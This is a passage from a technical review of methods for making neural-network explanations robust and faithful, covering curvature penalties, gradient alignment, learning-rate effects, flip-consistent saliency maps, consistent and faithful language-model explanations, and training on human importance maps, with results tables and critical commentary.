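Dombrowski and colleagues replace ReLU with Softplus, (1/β) ln(1 + e^(βz)), which rounds off the kink. Its second derivative is at most β/4, so a smaller β gives a gentler bend. With β = 10, the two gradients become (0.525, 0.475) and (0.475, 0.525), which are nearly the same. The output at both points rises from 1.00 to about 1.06, so the smoothed network computes a slightly different function.

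They made this replacement only when computing an explanation and left the trained network unchanged. This takes little compute, but the explanation then describes a different network from the one that made the decision. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) show in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* that the two networks can differ greatly. After they smoothed the activations of a trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, its attributions barely changed under attack, but its accuracy was 10% on a task with ten classes.

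### Penalising curvature

If smoothing happens during training instead, the explanation and the decision come from the same network. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, by some of the same researchers, starts from a bound on how far the gradient can turn:

‖∇g(x) − ∇g(x′)‖ ≤ H* × L

Here g is the score of the predicted class, L is the length of a path from x to x′, and H* is an upper limit on the size of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The bound holds for any change to the input, including the worst one.

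The most direct way to lower H* is to add a penalty ζ‖H(x)‖² for each training image. Computing the Hessian exactly takes one backward pass through the network per input value, or 3,072 passes for a CIFAR-10 image, so the researchers estimated ‖H(x)‖² instead. They drew a random vector v, computed v · ∇g(x), and differentiated the result with respect to the input. The squared length of this second gradient equals ‖H(x)‖² on average, and the estimate takes only two backward passes. They also used weight decay, because smaller weights lower a bound on the Hessian, and trained the networks with Softplus from the start.

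Combining all three techniques worked best. With noise of 2.5% of the pixel range, the correlation between the gradient maps before and after the noise rose from 0.32 to 0.73. For Integrated Gradients, it rose from 0.53 to 0.82. Moderate weight decay also improved accuracy, to as much as 88%, but each technique reduced accuracy when applied too strongly. The theory covers worst-case changes, but the experiments used random noise, so they don't show how well the networks would resist a deliberate attack.

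Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020) tested their penalty, Smooth Surface Regularization (SSR), against attacks in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*. SSR penalises the largest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian, which is the curvature in the direction where the loss bends most. The second derivative of ReLU is zero away from the kink, so they use a formula based on the gradients of the class scores and the predicted probabilities.

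With two classes, the formula reduces to p(1 − p)‖w‖², where p is the probability of one class and w is the gradient of the difference between the two scores. This captures the curvature from turning scores into probabilities but omits the kinks. A network can lower it by having small gradients or making very confident predictions, so SSR is similar to the penalties on input gradients.

Wang and colleagues tested two attacks on 500 CIFAR-10 images. SSR made attributions much more robust than ordinary training did, and about as robust as adversarial training did. IG-NORM was the most robust but took more training time and lost more accuracy. Its results also depended so much on the network's initial weights that Wang and colleagues reported only the best one. In a separate test on an ordinary network, changes designed to disturb the gradient map also disturbed the Integrated Gradients map,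 but affected SmoothGrad less. An attacker can therefore use the explainer that needs the least computation to attack one that needs more.

### Shrinking the gradients without aligning them

A penalty on the Hessian or on the distance between gradients can fall just because the gradients shrink, which doesn't change how any heat map looks. In the max(x₁, x₂) example, multiplying the output by 0.01 reduces the distance between the two gradients from 1.41 to 0.014, but all the credit still jumps from one pixel to the other.

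For this reason, Joo, Jeong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Robust Interpretation via Local Gradient Alignment*, add a term that depends only on the angle between the gradients:

½ (1 − cos(∇g(x), ∇g(x + δ)))

It is 0 when the gradients point in the same direction, ½ when they are at right angles, as in the example, and 1 when they are opposite. Joo and colleagues proved that, for a small step, this term is at most roughly the step's length times the size of the Hessian divided by the size of the gradient. Shrinking the Hessian and the gradient by the same factor leaves their ratio unchanged. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) divides the Hessian by the gradient for the same reason and calls the result normalised curvature.

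They also keep a penalty on the distance, because a term that ignores length would let the size of the gradients vary wildly. Both terms use one random δ per training step, so training involves no search for the worst change. Training took about four times as long as ordinary training of the same network on CIFAR-10, compared with nine times for the estimated Hessian penalty.

The table shows their results for gradient maps from a ResNet-18. ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Similarity is the cosine between the maps before and after adding random noise. Attacked insertion ranks the pixels by the map of a deliberately altered image, then runs the insertion test on the original image. The score is high if that map still ranks the pixels that drive the prediction near the top.

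| Dataset | Penalty | Accuracy (%) | Similarity | Insertion | Attacked insertion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | None | 94.0 | 0.724 | 40.8 | 31.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Hessian | 93.3 | 0.864 | 46.6 | 38.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Distance | 93.3 | 0.908 | 49.3 | 43.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Distance and angle | 93.0 | 0.931 | 53.4 | 48.9 |
| ImageNet-100 | None | 79.0 | 0.790 | 39.8 | 29.8 |
| ImageNet-100 | Hessian | 78.9 | 0.830 | 42.4 | 33.6 |
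| ImageNet-100 | Distance | 78.0 | 0.913 | 44.2 | 35.4 |
| ImageNet-100 | Distance and angle | 78.0 | 0.942 | 45.2 | 37.0 |

The better insertion scores suggest that the maps became more faithful as well as more stable. The distance penalty alone brought most of the improvement, so training real networks evidently doesn't lower that penalty only by shrinking their gradients. The angle term helped further, especially on CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell by only a point because Joo and colleagues chose the most stable setting within that limit.

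When the angle term was too strong, the maps highlighted edges whatever the picture showed. Similarity was very high, but insertion scores were low. These useless maps would have ranked among the best on a stability test alone.

Wang and Kong (2022), in *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity*, arrive at the angle by a different argument. Evaluations usually compare the order of the pixels, and distance is a poor guide to order. The attributions (6, 5, 1) and (4, 5, 1) both differ from (5, 4, 1) by a total of 2, but only the second swaps the top two features. Wang and Kong proved that, under certain assumptions, a higher cosine goes with a higher expected Kendall rank correlation. They then added a cosine term for Integrated Gradients to several kinds of adversarial training. One of these, TRADES, also keeps the predicted probabilities for the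 original and altered images close together. The table gives the top-k overlap, in percent, after an attack on the attributions.

| Training | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 32.2 | 42.8 | 46.7 |
| Adversarial | 34.4 | 32.0 | 72.2 |
| Adversarial with cosine term | 33.4 | 53.4 | 73.4 |
| TRADES | 36.4 | 57.0 | 78.3 |
| TRADES with cosine term | 56.1 | 80.6 | 80.3 |
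| IG-NORM | 36.1 | 51.8 | 74.5 |
| IG-SUM-NORM | 41.5 | 57.3 | 78.7 |
| SSR | 38.8 | 60.4 | 71.2 |

IG-SUM-NORM improved the overlap again, but by only 9 points on MNIST and 14 on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 26 and 33 in the original experiments. TRADES without any attribution term nearly matched it on two datasets. On Fashion-MNIST, ordinary adversarial training did worse than no defence, which fits the idea that it controls attributions only indirectly. Adding the cosine term to TRADES helped a lot on the two simpler datasets but little on CIFAR-10. Adding it to adversarial training slightly lowered the overlap on MNIST. How much these penalties help seems to depend heavily on the network and the rest of the loss.

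Training can also protect the order of the features without reducing curvature. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) trains the network to widen the gaps between feature scores. Two features with scores of 0.50 and 0.49 can easily swap places, while scores of 0.70 and 0.30 would have to change much more. But if both features really matter about equally, the training has to make the network rely on them unequally.

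### The effect of the learning rate

Mehrpanah and colleagues found that ordinary training can give some of this robustness without a penalty if the learning rate, the size of each training step, is high enough. Suppose the loss near a minimum is ½aw², where w is one weight and a is the curvature. A step with learning rate η changes w to (1 − ηa)w, which is further from the minimum if a is greater than 2/η. At η = 0.01, training can settle in a minimum with a curvature of up to 200, but at η = 0.1, the limit is 20. A high learning rate therefore makes training settle in flatter minima.

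This is curvature with respect to the weights, whereas attributions depend on curvature with respect to the input. The two are related because each layer multiplies its weights by its inputs. Mehrpanah and colleagues proved, under several assumptions, that a higher learning rate also leads to lower expected curvature with respect to the input. One assumption is that training has nearly converged, though they saw the effect much earlier in a small network.

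They trained two networks on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Sensitivity in the table is the largest change their attack found in the direction of the gradient map, minus a penalty for any change in the output. It is 0 if the map's direction never changes and at most about 2.

| Training | ResNet-50: accuracy (%) | ResNet-50: sensitivity | ViT: accuracy (%) | ViT: sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
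| Ordinary | 77 | 0.61 | 67 | 0.11 |
| High learning rate | 83 | 0.10 | 73 | 0.07 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 84 | 0.11 | 74 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 78 | 0.21 | 68 | 0.08 |
| Smoother activations | 75 | 0.10 | 63 | 0.07 |

A high learning rate improved robustness about as much as the penalty on input gradients, and the penalty made training roughly four times as slow. Several of the other methods fail at higher learning rates, so Mehrpanah and colleagues deliberately set the ordinary rate low, which somewhat favours the high rate in this comparison. The higher rate also raised accuracy by six points, so anyone who tunes the learning rate for accuracy may already have much of this robustness. The sensitivity varied a lot between images, and the researchers have not yet tried the method on full ImageNet or pretrained transformers.

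The benefit often doesn't extend to attention maps, another common explanation for transformers such as ViT. These maps show how much weight the network gives each patch of the image, and the weights always add up to 1. A high learning rate concentrates the weight on fewer patches, so an attack can move more of it elsewhere. When Mehrpanah and colleagues used a form of attention whose weights need not add up to 1, a high learning rate could make attention maps more robust too, depending on the activation function.

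### Whether human-looking gradients make predictions robust

Several groups had noticed that adversarially trained networks have gradient maps that look more sensible to people. Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019), in *Does Interpretability of Neural Networks Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, tested the reverse, whether a network with sensible-looking gradient maps resists attacks on its predictions. They took maps from an adversarially trained network, averaged them over noisy copies of each image, and set the low values to zero. They then trained a new network on unaltered images, penalizing the distance between its gradient maps and these processed maps.

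The MNIST experiments included two controls, one using the same target maps with their pixels shuffled and the other using maps from an ordinary network. They also included a network trained with a penalty on the size of all its gradients. The last column gives the average size of the gradient for the correct class.

| Training on MNIST | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) | Gradient size |
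| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 99.4 | 61.1 | 7.43 |
| Adversarial | 99.3 | 90.2 | 2.48 |
| Small gradients | 99.1 | 82.9 | 1.69 |
| Maps from robust network | 99.2 | 85.2 | 1.72 |
| Same maps, shuffled | 99.1 | 80.8 | 0.85 |
| Maps from ordinary network | 99.1 | 61.0 | 5.45 |

Matching the robust network's maps raised accuracy under attack by 24 points, but matching the shuffled maps, which show nothing a person would recognise, raised it by 20. Most of the benefit therefore came from small gradients. Noack and colleagues plausibly attribute the remaining four points to the content of the maps, but the shuffled maps also changed the size of the gradients, so the comparison doesn't isolate the content. On CIFAR-10, matching the maps was no better than penalising the size of the gradients (51.4% and 51.3% accuracy under attack). No people rated the maps, so the experiment tests resemblance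 to a robust network's gradients more than resemblance to human judgement.

Adversarial training remained the best defence on both datasets, with 57.4% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. Matching maps therefore does not replace it, but the two can be combined. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) adds a penalty for implausible attributions to adversarial training, which earlier methods seldom did.

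## Consistent explanations for flipped images and related questions

Training against worst-case changes protects an explanation from changes too small to see. But people also treat a photograph and its mirror image as the same case. Nearly every pixel differs between the two, so a search for worst-case changes that stays close to the original photograph never reaches the mirror image.

### Why the map should move

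When a picture is mirrored, its saliency map has to flip with it. Suppose the map highlights the head of a dog on the left of a photograph. Mirroring the photograph moves the head to the right, so a map that stayed in place would highlight whatever is now on the left, perhaps a patch of lawn.

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, define both kinds of behaviour. For a transformation g, such as a flip, and an explanation e(x):

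- Equivariance means e(g(x)) = g(e(x)), so the explanation changes in the same way as the input.
- Invariance means e(g(x)) = e(x), so the explanation stays the same.

Saliency maps should be equivariant, meaning they flip when the image flips, because each score belongs to a place in the picture. Explanations that cite training examples or concepts should be invariant, meaning they stay the same, since a mirrored dog still resembles the same dogs and still has fur. Crabbé and van der Schaar score an explainer by comparing its explanation of each transformed image with the explanation it should give, then averaging the similarity over many transformations. For example, if a strip of four pixels has attributions (0.9, 0.1, 0, 0), the mirrored strip should get (0, 0, 0.1, 0.9). If it does, the cosine similarity for the flip is 1 when testing for equivariance and 0 when testing for invariance.

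Both definitions assume that the transformation doesn't change the network's output. If flips never change the output, the chain rule guarantees that the input gradients flip with the picture. Integrated Gradients maps also flip with the picture if the baseline looks the same when flipped, as a black picture does. Other explainers can be inconsistent even when the output stays the same. In one example, a network gave a transformed picture of a T-shirt the same probability as the original, but Gradient SHAP, which averages gradients over random baselines, produced a clearly different map.

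Crabbé and van der Schaar's method can make any explainer more invariant by averaging its explanations over many transformations, but this doesn't help if the network itself relies on the dog in the original image and on the lawn in the flipped one. The transformations also have to be chosen carefully, because some change what the image means, as when mirroring turns a "b" into a "d".

### Training heat maps to follow the object

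In *Explainable Models with Consistent Interpretations*, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2021) put each training photograph in a random cell of a 2 × 2 grid and filled the other cells with photographs of other classes. The Grad-CAM heat map for the grid should match the map for the photograph alone, moved to the photograph's cell, with zeros everywhere else. The penalty is the sum of the absolute differences between the two maps.

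For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the share of the Grad-CAM map that fell on the three unrelated photographs dropped from 21.5% to 7.4%. On ordinary photographs, the share inside a human-drawn box around the object rose from 54.8% to 59.4%, while accuracy fell from 76.1% to 74.4%. Pillai and Pirsiavash also tested two other explainers on a different dataset, MS-COCO, and report that the improvement carries over to them. But with those explainers, the share on the unrelated photographs stayed between 73% and 75%, about what a map spread evenly over the grid would give. There was little improvement to carry over on that dataset, since even the Grad-CAM share fell by only one point.

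In a follow-up, Pillai, Abbasi Koohpayegani and colleagues (2021), in *Consistent Explanations by Contrastive Learning*, used random flips, crops and changes of scale instead of grids. A penalty that only requires the map to follow the picture has a trivial solution, because a map spread evenly over the picture looks the same after any flip. They therefore also push each map away from the maps of other pictures:

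−log [ e^(s₁/τ) / (e^(s₁/τ) + e^(s₂/τ) + … + e^(sₙ/τ)) ]

Here s₁ is the cosine similarity between the transformed map of a picture and the map of the transformed picture. The terms s₂ to sₙ compare the transformed map with the maps of other pictures in the batch, and τ is 0.5. The table shows the results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Map inside the box (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
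| Ordinary | 76.1 | 54.8 |
| Grid of four photographs | 74.4 | 59.4 |
| Contrastive | 74.6 | 71.8 |
| Contrastive, without other pictures | 74.8 | 39.8 |

Without the comparison to other pictures, the maps spread out and were worse than those of the ordinary network. With the comparison, the insertion score also rose from 0.486 to 0.522, which suggests that the maps became somewhat more faithful.

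With 32 pictures, the loss is 3.47 if all the maps are alike and 1.65 if every map follows its own picture perfectly and shares nothing with the others. On test images, the ordinary network's loss was 3.15 and the contrastive network's was 2.64, which left plenty of room for improvement. The share of the map inside the box rose by 17 points with Grad-CAM but by less than a point, from 74.8% to 75.5%, with another explainer.

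Whether contrastive training reduced accuracy depended on the task. On four datasets of similar-looking classes, such as types of aircraft, it raised accuracy by up to two points.

### Training the search for evidence

Jiao and colleagues object that Grad-CAM maps may not be faithful, in which case two maps can agree while the network uses different evidence. They instead propose LIMA, a greedy search over image regions. Its score is like the one in *Where Not to Learn*, with an added term for the network's confidence when given only the chosen regions. The search stops when those regions give the predicted class a probability of 0.7. The result is an ordered list of regions, such as a dog's head, then an ear, then a paw.

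Jiao and colleagues then flip both the picture and the list, and train the network so that the same search on the flipped picture would choose the same parts of the dog in the same order. At each step, every competing region r adds

max(0, q(r) − q(r*) + δ)

to the penalty, where q is the search score, r* is the region that should come next and δ is a margin. Suppose δ is 0.1, the head scores 1.5 and a patch of lawn scores 1.6. The penalty is 0.2, and it disappears once the head scores at least 0.1 more than the lawn. The penalty is averaged over all steps and competitors. A further term grows if the full list of flipped regions gives the class a probability below 0.7 plus the margin.

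This needs no second derivatives, because the penalty uses only the network's outputs for partly hidden pictures. To save time, training applies the penalty only at every twentieth step. It also skips pictures where the network's prediction is wrong or low-confidence, or where the evidence covers too much of the picture. An epoch on ImageNet took 5.4 hours, about twice as long as ordinary training. Contrastive training took equally long but needed 64 GB of memory, compared with 39 GB for this method.

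The next table gives results on ImageNet-100 for two vision transformers, ViT-B/16 and the larger ViT-L/16. Jiao and colleagues retrained the two earlier methods with maps from Grad-ECLIP, a gradient-based explainer better suited to transformers. Stability is the area shared by the regions found before and after a flip, divided by the total area they cover. The last two columns, one for each explainer, give the percentage of the explanation that falls inside a box around the object.

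| Network | Training | Accuracy (%) | Stability | Insertion | Deletion | In box, LIMA | In box, Grad-ECLIP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-B/16 | Ordinary | 93.60 | 0.14 | 0.450 | 0.136 | 55.1 | 74.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | Grid | 91.94 | 0.14 | 0.427 | 0.100 | 54.4 | 71.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | Contrastive | 92.60 | 0.13 | 0.410 | 0.313 | 53.4 | 64.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | Search penalty | 93.32 | 0.27 | 0.684 | 0.052 | 68.3 | 75.0 |
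| ViT-L/16 | Ordinary | 92.18 | 0.15 | 0.431 | 0.140 | 55.5 | 44.8 |
| ViT-L/16 | Grid | 89.78 | 0.15 | 0.391 | 0.086 | 54.1 | 47.0 |
| ViT-L/16 | Contrastive | 90.08 | 0.13 | 0.386 | 0.126 | 53.2 | 50.6 |
| ViT-L/16 | Search penalty | 91.91 | 0.23 | 0.549 | 0.021 | 66.9 | 50.5 |

The search penalty lowered accuracy by less than 0.3 points on either network. It nearly doubled stability on ViT-B/16 and raised it by about half on ViT-L/16, whereas the earlier methods didn't improve it.

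However, the stability score also rewards small regions. If the regions before and after the flip together cover more than two-thirds of the picture, the score is multiplied by the share of the picture they leave uncovered. On ViT-B/16, the regions covered 55% of the picture on average with ordinary training and 31% with the search penalty. Two regions of 55% placed independently would score about 0.08, and two regions of 31% would score 0.18. Smaller regions alone could explain much of the rise from 0.14 to 0.27.

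The stability, insertion and deletion scores also come from LIMA, the search that the penalty trains. The penalty directly rewards the network for recognising a class from a few regions, which is nearly what insertion measures. Grad-ECLIP is a more independent check, and the localisation gains measured with it were smaller, at one point on ViT-B/16 and about six on ViT-L/16. Contrastive training did equally well on ViT-L/16.

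If consistent evidence makes recognition more robust, the networks should also classify transformed pictures better. On full ImageNet, average accuracy on cropped, rotated, warped and rescaled pictures rose by 0.55 points for ResNet-50 and 0.33 for ConvNeXt-B, another standard network. Accuracy on normal pictures fell by 0.12 and 0.30 points respectively. These effects are small, and ConvNeXt-B got slightly worse on cropped and rotated pictures.

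The paper also gives three different areas (24%, 31% and 37%) for what seems to be the same ViT-B/16 network, and it still contains a note to fill in the name of a metric.

### Consistent answers to related questions

Language models can explain their answers in words. People use these explanations much as they use saliency maps, to predict what the model will do in similar cases. If a model answers that sparrows can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. A written explanation is not an attribution, though, because it doesn't score parts of the input and the model may have reached its answer in some other way.

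In *Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained a model to meet such expectations. They started with questions and explanations, and had GPT-4 write follow-up questions that could be answered from each explanation. Claude 2 then answered the follow-ups, with instructions to stay consistent with the original explanation. The researchers fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 on the results.

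To score consistency, the method uses a language model in place of a human reader. This model is given an explanation and predicts the trained model's answers to follow-up questions. The score is the share of predictions that match the actual answers. For example, if the predictions are yes, yes, yes and no, and the actual answers are yes, no, yes and no, the score is 75%.

| Test | Consistency before (%) | Consistency after (%) | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
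| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four training datasets, related questions | 66.7 | 73.3 | 56.1 | 58.8 |
| Seven new datasets, related questions | 76.1 | 79.4 | 66.5 | 68.8 |
| Seven new datasets, rephrased questions | 73.7 | 77.1 | n/a | n/a |

Consistency on related questions improved on all eleven datasets. Consistency on rephrased questions improved less evenly and fell slightly on BoolQ. Average accuracy rose, but accuracy fell by three to four points on three of the seven new datasets.

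Some of the accuracy gain may have come from using GPT-4 and Claude 2, which contain more knowledge than the model they helped to train. When LLaMA-2 generated its own training data for one dataset, consistency still rose by 4.4%, but accuracy fell by 5.4%.

A model can become more consistent by giving more careful explanations or by changing its other answers to match its explanations, which can make those answers wrong. In the paper's illustration of the training data, for example, the consistent follow-up answer is that penguins can fly because all birds can. Consistency also doesn't establish faithfulness, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge by treating the two as separate properties. A model could answer every question about birds from memorised facts and still give a general rule that fits all its answers.

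### Training on what the model actually does

Later work has moved from consistent text towards explanations that match the model's measured behaviour. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, name the 2024 method as one of the two most similar to theirs. They train the reasoning a model writes before its answer, rewarding reasoning that helps a second model predict the first model's answer to a changed question.

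In one version, researchers add a cue to a question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer A, and compare the answers with and without it. The reasoning should mention the cue's influence only if the cue changed the answer. When the reasoning misleads the second model, the first model rewrites it, with up to ten attempts. Training then favours the successful rewrite over the original.

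This worked well for cues. On a dataset of logical inferences, the second model detected only 12% of the cases where a cue changed the answer. After training, it detected 87%, with false alarms below 3%. The method performed poorly on cues that argue against an answer.

The gains were much smaller on closely related questions, the kind of test Chen and colleagues used. Predictions improved by about two points, and on two of four datasets this was because the answers became easier to guess without the reasoning. Training on cues did not carry over to related questions. Accuracy on the task usually fell by one or two points.

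Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for influences that nobody had planted. For example, the model Gemma misread a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 attempts. Renaming the inputs a and b reduced this to 1 in 30, so the original names were evidently misleading it. The researchers collected thousands of such experiments and trained two Qwen models on them in two ways.

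Training a model to predict whether an edit would change its behaviour worked on new kinds of prompts, including ones with planted cues. When the model was trained to write full explanations, these helped weaker models predict its behaviour but misled stronger ones, because the explanations confidently described effects that often didn't occur. Even the successful predictions may not come from special access to the model's own workings, because in a separate test a different model trained on the same data predicted the behaviour equally well.

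Other methods reward faithfulness more directly. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) generates five explanations of an answer, uses attributions to rank the input words by how much they mattered for each explanation and for the answer, and trains the model to prefer the explanation whose ranking is closest to the answer's. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and Pérez-Ortiz, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to reward explanations that disclose the factors behind a decision. The explanations' faithfulness score rose from near zero to as much as 0.66, and to 0.69 on tasks left out of training.

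A high score on one such measure may not predict high scores on the others. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trained models on several faithfulness measures and found that gains on one did not reliably carry over to the rest. In one case, even the score on the measure used for training barely changed.

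## Training on maps of what people look for in images

In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) trained networks on importance maps that people had made by playing games, covering nearly 200,000 ImageNet photographs. A network can learn from such maps that people recognise a dog mainly by its face, which it can't learn from photographs that a computer has automatically flipped or added noise to. Experts can also draw masks, as they did for the X-rays, but only for small collections.

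### Two games for collecting importance maps

Clicktionary and ClickMe are two-player games. One player sees a photograph and selects the parts that seem most important for recognising the object. Those parts appear on a blank canvas, and the other player tries to name the object as fast as possible. In Clicktionary both players are people, while in ClickMe the second player is VGG16, an older image network. A pixel's importance is the probability that a player selects it.

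Clicktionary covers 200 images and ClickMe another 196,499. Fel and colleagues consider the Clicktionary maps more reliable, but only ClickMe is large enough for training. Players mostly ignored the surroundings and chose the faces of animals and the working parts of tools, such as the blade of a shovel.

The maps record what people believe is important, which may differ from what their eyes and brains use. ClickMe players may also have learned which parts VGG16 responds to, in which case their maps partly reflect that network.

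### How closely ordinary networks agree with people

Fel and colleagues measured the Spearman correlation between the human maps and the input gradients of 84 networks. To measure how well people agree with each other, they repeatedly split the ClickMe players into two random halves, whose maps had an average correlation of 0.66. They divided each network's correlation by this figure, so a network with an alignment of 100% would agree with people as well as people agree with each other.

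The best-aligned network, DenseNet121, reached only 38%, which is a raw correlation of about 0.25. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, alignment fell as accuracy rose. ConvNext, the most accurate at 85.8%, had an alignment of 22%, the same as BagNet33, which was 63% accurate. The Clicktionary maps gave a similar trade-off, and it persisted when the researchers shrank the ClickMe maps by a factor of 4 or 16, so pixel-level noise in the gradients can't be the whole explanation.

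A very simple control makes these scores even less impressive. Fel and colleagues averaged the ClickMe maps into a single map, which is brightest in the middle, probably because photographers tend to centre their subject. Used for every image, this map agreed with the individual human maps better than half of the networks did, so a network could get a middling score without locating the object at all. However, 42 networks scored higher than the average map, so its score must have been below 38%. A score well above that requires more than a preference for the centre.

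### The harmonizer's loss

Fel and colleagues call their training method the neural harmonizer. Its loss is

L = task loss + λ₁ Σᵢ ‖z(Pᵢ(g))⁺ − z(Pᵢ(h))⁺‖ + λ₂ Σⱼ θⱼ²

where g is the network's saliency map, h is the human map, and the last term keeps the weights θⱼ small. The middle term is the explanation penalty. For each image, training computes it as follows:

1. Take the input gradient as the saliency map g.
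2. Turn g and h into Gaussian pyramids. A pyramid is a series of copies of the map, each a blurred and shrunken version of the one before, and Pᵢ is the copy at level i.
3. Standardise each copy (z) by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation.
4. Replace negative values with zero (⁺), which leaves only the pixels of above-average importance.
5. Measure the distance between the network's copy and the human copy at each level, and add up the distances.

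Suppose a strip of four pixels has the human map (0, 0, 0, 0.8) and the gradient map (0, 0, 5, 5). After steps 3 and 4, these become (0, 0, 0, 1.73) and (0, 0, 1, 1), which are 1.24 apart. For the next level, averaging each pair of pixels, as a simple substitute for blurring, gives (0, 0.4) and (0, 5). Both become (0, 1), so the distance is 0 and the total penalty is 1.24. If the gradient map were (5, 5, 0, 0), on the wrong side of the strip, the distances would be 2.24 and 1.41, for a total of 3.65. The pyramid thus gives near misses a small penalty, which suits human maps because players don't click with pixel precision.

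Multiplying the gradients by ten doesn't change the penalty in this example, so a network can't lower it by shrinking them. Standardising also avoids the problem that deterred Ross and colleagues from enlarging relevant gradients, because the harmonizer requires only information about which pixels should matter more than others.

### Accuracy and alignment after training

Fel and colleagues harmonized VGG16, ResNet-50, EfficientNet-B0 and the transformer ViT-B/16. They trained on all of ImageNet but applied the penalty only to images with a ClickMe map. In *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) reported results for these four designs and two more, ConvNext Tiny and MaxViT Tiny. The table shows the networks after training.

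| Harmonized network | Penalty weight | Accuracy (%) | Alignment (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG16 | 2 | 69.3 | 61.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 2 | 77.2 | 45.0 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 20 | 77.5 | 52.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | 5 | 75.7 | 72.6 |
| ConvNext Tiny | 1 | 75.9 | 73.2 |
| MaxViT Tiny | 1 | 78.6 | 45.3 |

All six are better aligned than the best ordinary network in the original comparison. Fel and colleagues give exact starting figures only for the ViT and plot those of the other three. The ViT's alignment rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its accuracy rose by 4%, from about 72%. They say VGG16 and ResNet-50 improved similarly, while EfficientNet-B0 became much better aligned but hardly more accurate. ResNet-50's accuracy gain may have been closer to one point, since the ordinary ResNet-50 in Pillai and Pirsiavash's experiments scored 76.1%. The harmonized networks also agreed better with the Clicktionary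 maps, which were not used in training.

A stronger penalty reduced accuracy only slightly. *Adversarial Alignment* (Linsley, Feng and colleagues, 2023) trained MaxViT Tiny and ConvNext Tiny with penalty weights from 1 to 10. For MaxViT Tiny, alignment rose from 45.3% to 59.0% while accuracy fell from 78.6% to 78.1%. For ConvNext Tiny, accuracy also fell by half a percentage point, but alignment stayed between 71% and 75%. The table above uses the weights that gave the best accuracy, so it understates how well aligned MaxViT Tiny can become.

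The reason accuracy rose is less clear. Fel and colleagues checked that ResNet-50 and VGG16, trained the same way without the penalty, matched their published accuracy. They didn't try the penalty with shuffled maps or plain outlines of the object. The harmonizer's gain may therefore come from showing the network where the object is, as much of the gain in *Where Not to Learn* apparently did, rather than from anything specific to human judgement.

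### Whether the networks use the features people use

Agreement with a human map measures an explanation's plausibility, and the harmonizer directly rewards this agreement. To find out whether a network relies on the highlighted pixels, researchers need tests that don't use gradients.

Fel and colleagues ran one such test with 199 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants saw greyscale pictures of five kinds of animal and five kinds of vehicle, and had about half a second to press a key for "animal" or "not animal". Each picture showed between 1% and 100% of the object's important pixels against noise. The visible region grew outwards from the pixel that Clicktionary players had rated most important. The researchers plotted how accuracy rose as more of the object became visible, for both people and networks. They counted a network's answer as "animal" if the most probable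 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes was an animal. They scaled each curve by accuracy on the complete pictures, because people in a hurry make mistakes even on those.

Among ordinary networks, the more accurate ones were again less similar to people, and BagNet33 had the most human-like curve. The harmonized networks, especially the ViT, broke this pattern, although they were not trained to do so. The ordinary ViT used the visible pixels less efficiently than people or the harmonized ViT did.

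This is the best evidence that harmonization changes more than the map. The experiment works like an insertion test in which pixels appear in order of their importance to people. A network does well only if it can recognise the animal from those pixels, whatever its gradients look like. However, the test used just ten categories, and map scores predict its results imperfectly. Across the ordinary networks, similarity to the human curve correlated at 0.51 with ClickMe alignment and at only 0.21 with Clicktionary alignment, which was not significant.

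Recordings from monkeys gave a similar result. Linsley and colleagues used networks to predict the activity of 95 neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, a brain area involved in recognising objects, while two monkeys looked at different parts of 28 images. They fitted the predictions to the activity of units inside each network, without using gradients. In all three sets of recordings, the harmonized networks predicted the neurons' activity significantly better than the best of 135 ordinary networks. However, the recordings came from areas selected for their response to faces, and ClickMe maps emphasise the faces of animals. This may have given the harmonized networks an advantage that wouldn't extend to other neurons.

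The ViT's attention maps, however, barely changed. Their correlation with the ClickMe maps was 0.39 for the ordinary network and 0.38 for the harmonized one. The ordinary ViT's attention maps already agreed with people better than its gradients did. Fel and colleagues conclude that the harmonizer affects how a ViT combines visual information into a decision, but not where it attends.

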